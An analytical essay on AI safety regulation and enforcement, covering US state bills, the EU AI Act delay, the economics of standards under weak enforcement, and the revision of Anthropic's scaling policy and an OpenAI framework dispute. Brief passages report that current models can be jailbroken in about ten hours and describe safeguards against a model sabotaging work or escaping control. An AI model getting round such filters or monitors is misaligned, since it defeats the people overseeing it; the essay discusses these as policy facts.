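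Uncertainty about the risk explains the veto better than it explains the later cuts. Newsom stressed in his veto message that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing quickly, and he commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025. CSIS notes that the report suggested both whistleblower protections and outside evaluations. Legislators therefore had expert support for both, yet they cut the evaluation requirement from SB 53 and kept the cheaper whistleblower protections.

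Cost probably had its effect through lobbying. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among SB 1047's opponents, with Anthropic and Elon Musk giving it cautious support. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 too. But a company's compliance costs don't predict its position very well. ABC News reports that startups fiercely opposed SB 1047, even though most of them would have had no direct duties under it. The bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Some startups may have feared that the large developers would stop offering models they could build on, or that a later bill would cover them.

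The split among the large companies also fits poorly with the competition models. SB 1047 would have applied to all of them, yet most of those named opposed it. They may have thought the risk was low, expected foreign developers to escape the rule, or wanted common rules of a different kind.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The final text dropped outside evaluation, the deployment ban and whistleblower protections. CSIS describes the opposition to outside evaluation as fierce. An earlier version also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The final text replaced this coverage with California's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

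Many of these changes made New York's law more like California's, which saves companies from following two sets of rules. But neither cost nor uniformity can explain why the whistleblower protections were cut, because they cost little and California has them.

Federal pressure may have contributed. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025. That same month, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Federal hostility can't explain California's 2024 veto, which came while President Biden's executive order on AI safety was still in force. But it could have helped weaken SB 53, because the Trump administration had already proposed limits on funding in July 2025.

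Illinois kept its audit requirement in 2026 despite the federal threats. CSIS says concern about AI safety within the Trump administration had grown significantly since Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, and state legislators may have become more worried as well. But the audit only checks whether a company follows its own framework, so it is also easier to meet than the tests California and New York dropped. Redwood's account fits this fairly well, since outsiders can easily recognise an audit report even if they learn little from it about the danger.

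### Europe's postponement

The European Union made its main retreat on AI safety requirements after adopting them. The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026, with some following in August 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

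The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European business, so cost and readiness are hard to separate. The frontier rules, by comparison, became enforceable on 2 August 2026 as planned, although they bind some of the world's most powerful companies. The Code of Practice for those companies had been finished a year earlier, and far fewer businesses had to comply. Unfinished standards are therefore the best explanation for the timing of the postponement, and cost was a strong reason to accept a long one.

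The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. So European legislators were still willing to add a requirement while cutting others. Almost every voter can understand the ban, and it costs most AI companies very little.

### What Washington would accept

After Mythos, the White House briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The June 2026 executive order made the review voluntary. On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Such a restriction could easily cost a company with customers worldwide more than anything in the state laws.

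The directive needed no vote, relied on existing powers and concerned two models that one company had already built. A legislature writing a rule for future models has none of these advantages. Estimates based only on past bills could therefore understate the chance of adoption just after an alarming event, at least for measures an agency can impose by itself.

Three months later the government went back to voluntary measures. On 29 September the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) and of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company is to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.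 The accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, although several of the companies' leaders had supported slowing down that same month.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included outside audits, but have now agreed to outside checks voluntarily. Voluntary checks are cheaper for them because nobody can fine them for doing the checks badly. The agreement also doesn't change the race between them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, because the labs use some of the added safety to go faster. If they also agreed on a common pace, the chance would be about 4%. The accord's text leaves open turning its steps into law, but each company would still choose its own speed.

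## How strict should a rule be if it cannot be fully enforced?

When legislators do pass a strict rule, the enforcing agency may lack the staff or legal power to make everyone comply. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for pollution and workplace safety. They usually assume that a firm complies if doing so costs less than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. That chance varies a great deal. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, puts an American firm's chance of a workplace safety inspection in any given year below one in 100, while water polluters face an inspection every year and must file monthly reports.

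### When a stricter standard produces less safety

In 1979 the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser analysed standards backed by a penalty that is the same for small and large violations. They concluded that an agency with too few resources should usually choose a milder standard than it would if it could get everyone to comply.

Suppose that meeting a safety standard s costs a firm x·s², where x measures how expensive safety is for that firm. Values of x are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across firms. Any firm that falls short of the standard faces an expected penalty P of 4. Since the penalty is the same however far short a firm falls, a firm that doesn't comply spends nothing on safety.

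With a standard of 2, even the firm with the highest costs pays 1 × 2² = 4 to comply, which is no more than the penalty, so every firm complies and average safety is 2. With a standard of 4, compliance costs 16x, so only firms with x of 0.25 or less comply. A quarter of the firms supply 4 and the rest supply nothing, so average safety is 1.

Doubling the standard halves safety and raises firms' costs. Firms spend an average of 2 each under the milder standard, all of it on safety, and 3.5 under the stricter one, of which 0.5 goes to safety and 3 to penalties.

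In this example, average safety is highest when the standard equals the square root of the expected penalty, P. Making the standard twice as strict quadruples the penalty needed to get everyone to meet it, so a standard of 4 would take an expected penalty of 16. An agency that can't raise the penalty can still choose a standard that suits the penalty it has.

### Why the shape of the penalty matters

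It is often wrong to assume that violators make no effort to comply. Keeler (1990) argues in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* that firms seldom ignore pollution standards completely where there is any enforcement. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites an early American study of air pollution that found 65% of sources in violation. But those sources were in violation only 11% of the time, and their excess emissions came to 10% of the standard.

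Carol Jones's *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (1989) showed that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the expected penalty is p for each unit by which a firm falls short of the standard s. A firm that supplies safety a has a total cost of x·a² + p(s − a). It adds safety until the next unit would cost more than the penalty it avoids, so it supplies s or p/(2x), whichever is smaller. Raising s lowers neither number, so a stricter standard can't make any firm supply less safety, provided none leaves the market.

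The penalty can also rise faster than the shortfall, for example with its square. The table compares the three shapes using the same firms. The rates are set so that a firm doing nothing under a standard of 2 faces an expected penalty of 4 under all three shapes.

| Standard | Average safety, fixed penalty of 4 | Average safety, penalty of 2 × shortfall | Average safety, penalty of shortfall squared |
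|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.10 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 2.77 |

At a standard of 2, the fixed penalty works best because it punishes small violations as much as large ones. At 4 it works worst, partly because the total penalty for doing nothing has grown to 8 in the third column and 16 in the fourth. The compliance rate is a poor measure of safety here. With a standard of 4, a quarter of firms comply fully under both the fixed and the proportional penalty, but average safety is more than twice as high under the proportional one because the other firms still do something.

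With the squared penalty, a stricter standard makes almost every firm do more, even though almost none complies fully. Carol Jones found that the inspection and penalty policies in American environmental statutes of the time suggested that agencies short of resources should make standards stricter to compensate, the opposite of the 1979 advice. Drawing on Jones's work, Keeler notes that even a fixed fine can act like a graduated one if inspectors are more likely to detect large violations.

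A cap on the penalty is one of three things that can undo this result. If the proportional penalty can't exceed 4, then under a standard of 4, any firm with x above 0.25 does best by supplying nothing and paying the maximum. Average safety falls from 2.39 to 1, the same as with the fixed penalty.

Firms may also fight the fine. Heyes describes a 1989 model by the economist Kambhu in which firms can spend money on lawyers to reduce what they pay. For example, if lawyers costing 2 can halve any penalty, the firm with x = 1 and a proportional penalty of 2 won't hire them under a standard of 2, and it supplies 1 unit of safety. Under a standard of 4, the penalty is large enough to make hiring them worthwhile. With the penalty halved, the firm supplies only 0.5 units.

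Finally, *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) points out that regulated firms can stay out of an activity altogether instead of complying with the rules or violating them. An AI developer might withhold a model from Europe, for example. Europeans would then be safer from direct misuse of the model, but not from a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

### When full compliance is worth having

An agency that can choose both the standard and the penalty has better options. Arguedas (2008), in *To Comply or Not To Comply?*, models a regulator and one polluting firm. The regulator wants to minimise the total of the firm's clean-up costs, the damage from pollution, and the costs of inspecting and of collecting fines. With the fines already set, inducing full compliance is best if

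(m + tF₀) · f″(0)/f′(0) ≤ t · f′(0)

Here m is the cost of an inspection, t is the cost to society of collecting each dollar in fines, and F₀ is the part of the fine that is the same for every violation. The rate for the first small violation is f′(0), and f″(0) is how quickly the rate climbs after that. The left side is what the regulator could save on enforcement by tightening the standard and inspecting less, with pollution unchanged. The right side is the extra cost of collecting fines from a firm that now violates the standard. Full compliance is therefore more attractive when inspections are cheap and fines are expensive to collect.

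Arguedas finds that the best policy always induces compliance if the regulator can also design the fine. In one of the paper's examples, the ideal amount of pollution would be 1 if enforcement were free. When the fine is the square of the amount by which the firm exceeds the standard, the regulator does best with a standard of 0.5 and a one in four chance of inspection, and the firm emits 1.5. The regulator could instead set the standard at 1.5 and charge 2 for each unit above it. The firm would emit the same amount with the same chance of inspection, but it would be complying, so there would be no fines to collect.

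Arguedas recommends a standard somewhat milder than the ideal, a proportional fine at the highest feasible rate, and just enough inspections to make the firm comply. If a legislature has already fixed a very strict standard, it may be best to allow some violations, with fines that rise steeply. The model assumes that the regulator knows the firm's costs. *The Cost-Effective Choice of Policy Instruments to Cap Aggregate Emissions* extends it to several firms whose costs the regulator can only estimate, and finds that the cheapest way to reach a total emissions target is to give each firm its own standard and enforce it fully.

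Corrupt enforcement is another reason to choose a milder standard. In Immordino and Pagano's *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (2003), inspectors can demand bribes from firms that comply as well as from firms that don't. If a compliant firm still loses a share α of the penalty to bribes, compliance saves it only 1 − α of the penalty. With a penalty of 4 and an α of one half, the effective penalty in the first example is 2, and the best standard falls from 2 to about 1.4. A regulator who wants to maximise social welfare should therefore lower the standard as corruption rises, or as the largest possible penalty falls. A regulator who wants bribes might raise or lower it. Immordino and Pagano found that more corrupt countries have laxer environmental standards, which fits a regulator who maximises welfare, though a correlation can't establish the motive.

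The same reasoning applies without bribery if honest developers suffer almost as much as dishonest ones. Suppose Larkfield tests its model thoroughly, finds a danger and reports it. It may then face bad headlines and lawsuits, while a rival that ran a token test has nothing to report. Larkfield therefore gains less from honesty than the amount of the fine it avoids, and a stricter testing rule could widen that difference.

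### How large are the fines in AI laws?

For a large company, the American fines are close to a fixed fee. The penalty clauses in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* tie the amount to the severity of the violation, but the caps are so low that severity makes little difference. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

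Suppose Larkfield has revenue of $20 billion a year, less than several real frontier developers, and used $1 billion worth of computing power to train its model.

| Law | Maximum fine | What the maximum depends on | Maximum for Larkfield | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Nothing | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Earlier violations | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
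| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Size of the company | $600 million | 3% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Cost of the model and earlier violations | $100 million, then $300 million | 0.5%, then 1.5% |

Larkfield earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose it has promised the sixty-day test in its safety framework, so that skipping the test breaks the law in California and New York. Skipping it would still gain Larkfield $200 million in sales from the earlier release. If its two rivals ran the test, Larkfield would also gain a two-month lead. That lead would raise its chance of winning the $50 billion prize from 33.3% to about 36.7% under the contest formula used earlier, an increase worth roughly $1.7 billion.

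Even if California's attorney general were certain to find out, it would take 200 separate violations at the maximum fine to cancel out Larkfield's extra sales alone. A prosecutor could count each missed duty as a violation, but would struggle to reach 200. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. Restoring that maximum would do little to enforce an expensive duty, because the fine would still be only 5% of the extra sales.

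The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would outweigh the extra sales if Larkfield expected a more than one-in-three chance of paying it. Even a certain fine wouldn't outweigh the extra sales and the lead combined. The EU can also have a model recalled, which would take away some of the gain from releasing it early. For a company with many European customers, a recall may be a bigger threat than the fine.

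A fine that scales with revenue doesn't necessarily get larger as the violation gets worse. The EU's maximum fine depends on the size of the company, which helps because larger companies usually gain more from breaking a rule. But Carol Jones's result holds only if the penalty depends on how far a company falls short of the rule. The European Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a violation, so its fines could increase with the shortfall up to the cap, depending on how it sets them.

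Keeler notes that under several US federal environmental statutes, part of the fine is meant to equal what the firm gained by not complying. For Larkfield, that part would be at least $200 million. A fine of that size would still be too small to deter violations if regulators caught only some of them. With a one in four chance of detection, the fine would have to be four times the gain.

The American fines are still useful for enforcing inexpensive duties. A developer can publish a safety framework for far less than $1 million, and anyone can see whether it has done so. The fine is large enough to enforce that duty, but much too small to make a developer keep a promise to delay a valuable model. Legislators who want to add expensive duties to these laws would therefore need much larger penalties, or some other reason to expect compliance.

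### Where the models fit AI badly

In the models above, a regulator sets the standard, but under the American state laws developers largely set their own. Larkfield might therefore respond to a larger fine by promising less in its framework instead of doing more. To avoid this, legislators would have to put minimum safeguards in the law itself.

The models also assume many firms, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. Average safety is a poor measure of risk if the least careful developer can cause a catastrophe. In the example with the proportional penalty, the firm with the highest costs supplies 1 unit of safety under any standard of 1 or more. Raising the standard from 2 to 4 improves the average but leaves that firm at 1. Only a higher penalty rate, or one that rises with the shortfall, would make it supply more.

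Economists sometimes accept that the firms with the highest compliance costs will violate a rule. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* treats this as a possible remedy for a rule that ignores differences in cost, since those firms can pay the penalty instead. This makes sense for a pollutant that does the same harm wherever it comes from, but much less for AI, because the firm with the highest costs may have the most dangerous model.

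When there are few firms, it is practical to set a separate standard for each, but a large firm can influence the rules it will face. *Rules versus Standards* describes how a firm may do less than it should now to get a more favourable regulation later, if it knows that the regulator is watching to learn what compliance costs. Larkfield could run its first sixty-day test slowly and expensively, then cite the cost when the legislature reviews the rule.

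Fines are also only part of the penalty. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, warns clients that they could lose goodwill among people who use AI. In a scandal, Larkfield could lose customers and staff worth far more than $1 million, so the American laws are a stronger deterrent than their fines alone. But the damage probably depends more on whether there is a scandal than on how far the company fell short, so it may work like a fixed penalty. It is also likely to shrink if most developers break the same rule, because customers would have no better developer to switch to. Both are reasons to prefer a clear standard that most developers can meet over an ambitious one that most will miss.

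Some harms are too large for any fine or damages to cover. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Victims could sue, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't cover the damages it owes. Heyes cites evidence that some American corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets to limit what they can be made to pay. Penalties therefore have to apply to missing safeguards before anyone is hurt, as they do in the AI laws.

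The hardest problem is measuring safety. A regulator can charge for each tonne of excess pollution, but AI safety has no agreed unit. The regulator could charge Larkfield for each day of testing it skipped, but that wouldn't penalise useless tests. The expected penalty may therefore drop almost to zero once the company files its paperwork, though better auditing could change that. Official records can overstate compliance even for air pollution, which inspectors can measure. Heyes cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant really were.

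Researchers disagree about whether vague duties make weak enforcement worse. *Legal Standards and Incomplete Monitoring* (2022) argues that regulators can raise penalties to make up for poor monitoring of a precise rule, but often can't when a duty is open-ended, so more firms fail to comply. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) points to an opposite effect. Firms that see a precise rule go unenforced learn that the agency lacks the capacity to act, but when a vague rule goes unenforced they can't be sure why, and some may keep complying. In AI this uncertainty may not last long, because a few well-advised companies deal with the same small agencies repeatedly. A vague duty to take "adequate" precautions might keep them cautious for the first year or two, but relying on it for longer would be risky.

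## What happened when AI companies bound themselves to costly safeguards?

The closest thing to a real test of an expensive AI safety requirement is Anthropic's September 2023 promise to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote, carried out and revised the rule itself, and fines played no part. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and several of the people involved have publicly explained what they think went wrong.

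### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 a stricter one for more capable models. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away.

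The original wording was firm. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of 1 April 2026, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. (Scaling means training more powerful models, mostly by using more computing power.)

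The policy also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic broadened it. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. After that change, all of Anthropic's safeguards depended in principle on what rivals did.

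The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Williams and Freund's account show what happened to the demanding parts:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards lag, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider escape clause; full tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
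| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; costliest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are persuasive. The three-month cycle, for instance, had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of developing better ones. But most of the changes in the table made the policy easier to comply with.

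### What the policy achieved

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low but hadn't established that they were dangerous. Nine months later, after paying for a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could have used that uncertainty to delay them, but Anthropic applied them anyway.

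Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives the fullest account of the results. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he counts resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) as a partial success. Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These automated filters check both users' requests and the model's answers.

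Building the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided on exemptions, and made sure that partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something very similar to the policy, because it made the goal official across the company.

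Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputes the size of this success. He replied to Karnofsky that anyone can jailbreak any current model with roughly ten hours of effort, which he considers a minor inconvenience to someone serious about building a biological weapon. He admits he spent only about five hours thinking about the question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) offers some support for his figure. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a jailbreak that worked across many hacking requests. That test involved another company's model and another kind of misuse, so Anthropic's filters may be harder to beat. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it got.

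The second half of ASL-3 was meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expanded its security hiring and engineering, and it limited how much data could leave its network. But its staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others read the standard as less demanding, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met their version without the new network limits.

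Anthropic settled on the lower standard in Version 2.2, in the same month that ASL-3 came into force. It reasoned that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. That may well be right, but the company narrowed its own expensive duty just as it was about to apply, without needing outside approval.

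### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

The next levels would have been far more demanding. Karnofsky worried most about two thresholds. A model would cross CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Most people took the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps make its models resist jailbreaks by them too.

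Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The research institute RAND has described SL5, its highest security standard, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

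According to Karnofsky, a requirement this far out of reach did harm before it applied. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the lines would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down while its rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but didn't expect the pressure to ease as models improved.

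Larkfield shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose its tests are inconclusive and its staff think there is about an even chance that the new model has crossed the line. If they say it has, Larkfield must stop for a year and lose billions of dollars. Otherwise work continues, and nobody outside the company can check their judgment. The staff can avoid the pause just by asking for another test whenever a result looks bad and stopping when one looks good.

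Karnofsky also warns that people carrying out a safeguard they find broadly unreasonable may work hard at meeting "its letter rather than its spirit". Such safeguards can also take up the time of the staff who care most about safety, and turn everyone else against safety measures in general. He therefore wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He says this is because he expects the approach to reduce risk more, not because he values profits for their own sake.

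Karnofsky concludes from Anthropic's record that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Jailbreak resistance was such a target, and the company organised itself around it. For security against state attackers, staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

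This argument depends on his view that a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little good. He thinks Anthropic would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", because a company that can't show its model is safe may still be far from able to convince others that it is dangerous. Some rivals would have treated the pause as an opportunity. He can imagine circumstances in which one company should pause, but he doesn't think anyone can reliably write them down in advance.

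### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for every frontier developer, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The difference is clearest for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even hackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't use it or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

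Williams and Freund point out a less noticed loss in version 3.0, which dropped a lower threshold from the old policy and the duty attached to it. That threshold applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

A pause is still possible. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it says it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It says it will also delay if needed to match its competitors, provided all those with such models have strong safeguards. It admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts from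 weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the change. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but isn't bound to meet. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out a lot of important information, although METR has since reviewed part of one report.

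### The critics

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepts that Anthropic was right to say openly that it wouldn't keep its promises. "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later," he writes. But he insists that the commitments were promises and that people relied on them. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a sceptic on LessWrong that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them hadn't read the policy.

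Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes much of this. He thinks much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He considers this poor judgment, including on his own part. He also agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree most sharply about how the public should react when a company loosens its rules. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only enforcement these commitments had. If nobody objects to a broken promise as such, a company loses nothing by making promises it may not keep. The public can only withdraw its trust, whereas a regulator can fine a company and still agree to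 change a bad rule.

Mowshowitz also objects to the new conditions. The old escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival was passing a threshold without proper ones, but now Anthropic may cross the threshold first. He expects "you should see the other guys" to become an excuse for almost any risk. He also doubts that public goals will motivate the company as strongly as the threat of a pause. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost.

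Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their frameworks without adding transparency in return. They also think Anthropic could have bound itself to less demanding measures, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

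In their view, however, the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise until it became inconvenient and then used the escape clause. The second option would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if that was false. They prefer that Anthropic withdrew the promise and openly explained why, and they value the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way. They think that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

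Others have been more critical. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but urges it to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". In November the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the Center's three main charges: that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, that it warns about self-improving AI while advertising it to investors, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

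"Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the release of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on its website and Karnofsky published thousands of words about. It better describes the change to ASL-3 security. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of a shared view about pausing.

That loss of trust doesn't seem to have cost the company much money. Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the statement appeared. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors may have liked the company better without a promise to stop. This is discouraging for anyone who expected reputation to enforce a costly pledge.

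### Hollowed out, withdrawn or useful?

All three descriptions fit some part of the policy. The work on jailbreaks is the best evidence that a costly commitment can be useful. That work outlasted the pause, since Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The evidence for what would have happened otherwise is mostly the account of Karnofsky, who had a stake in the policy's reputation but also criticises it freely.

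ASL-3 security looks more like partial hollowing out, because Anthropic kept the name but shortened the list of attackers the standard had to stop. More hollowing out may have happened in the company's judgments about its models, which outsiders can't easily check. Mowshowitz thinks that by early 2026 Anthropic was mostly releasing models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable, whatever its policy implied.

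Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause openly, before any model had triggered it. Doing so was more honest than complying in name only, but it gives no more protection. The commitment lasted 29 months and ended when Anthropic's leaders thought the most dangerous thresholds might be less than two years away.

It is hard to tell whether the threat of a pause produced the gains on jailbreaks. Karnofsky thinks most of the policy's force came from a publicly declared goal that managers would have been embarrassed to miss. If so, the Roadmap should work about as well. If the threat mattered more, Anthropic will probably miss or soften its harder goals in the next few years.

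Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos slightly supports Karnofsky's view. Less than two months after version 3.0 of its policy, the company withheld the model because of its hacking skills, even though version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking. It therefore accepted a large cost that its policy didn't require. Mowshowitz had written shortly before the decision that he had more hope for a company taking a stand in the present than for one promising to take a stand later.

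### OpenAI's ambiguous sentence

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to a dispute in the same month as Anthropic's revision. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI added safeguards against customers who might use the model for hacking. The dispute was about other safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from sabotaging work or escaping control while OpenAI's staff used it.

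The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI had already written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that the safeguards always applied. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

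The case depended on the interpretation, because OpenAI nearly conceded everything else. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the same report that this wasn't adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal risks would require.

OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment and assumed that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI had the safeguards that the first assumption triggered ready, but not the ones it would have needed if it had assumed the model was capable of long-range autonomy. The system card also contains some evidence against OpenAI's assumption about autonomy. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model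 still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company is "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. None of these critics is neutral, and OpenAI may have intended the meaning it now claims. But it could have clarified the wording earlier, and instead settled the question in its own favour when it released the model.

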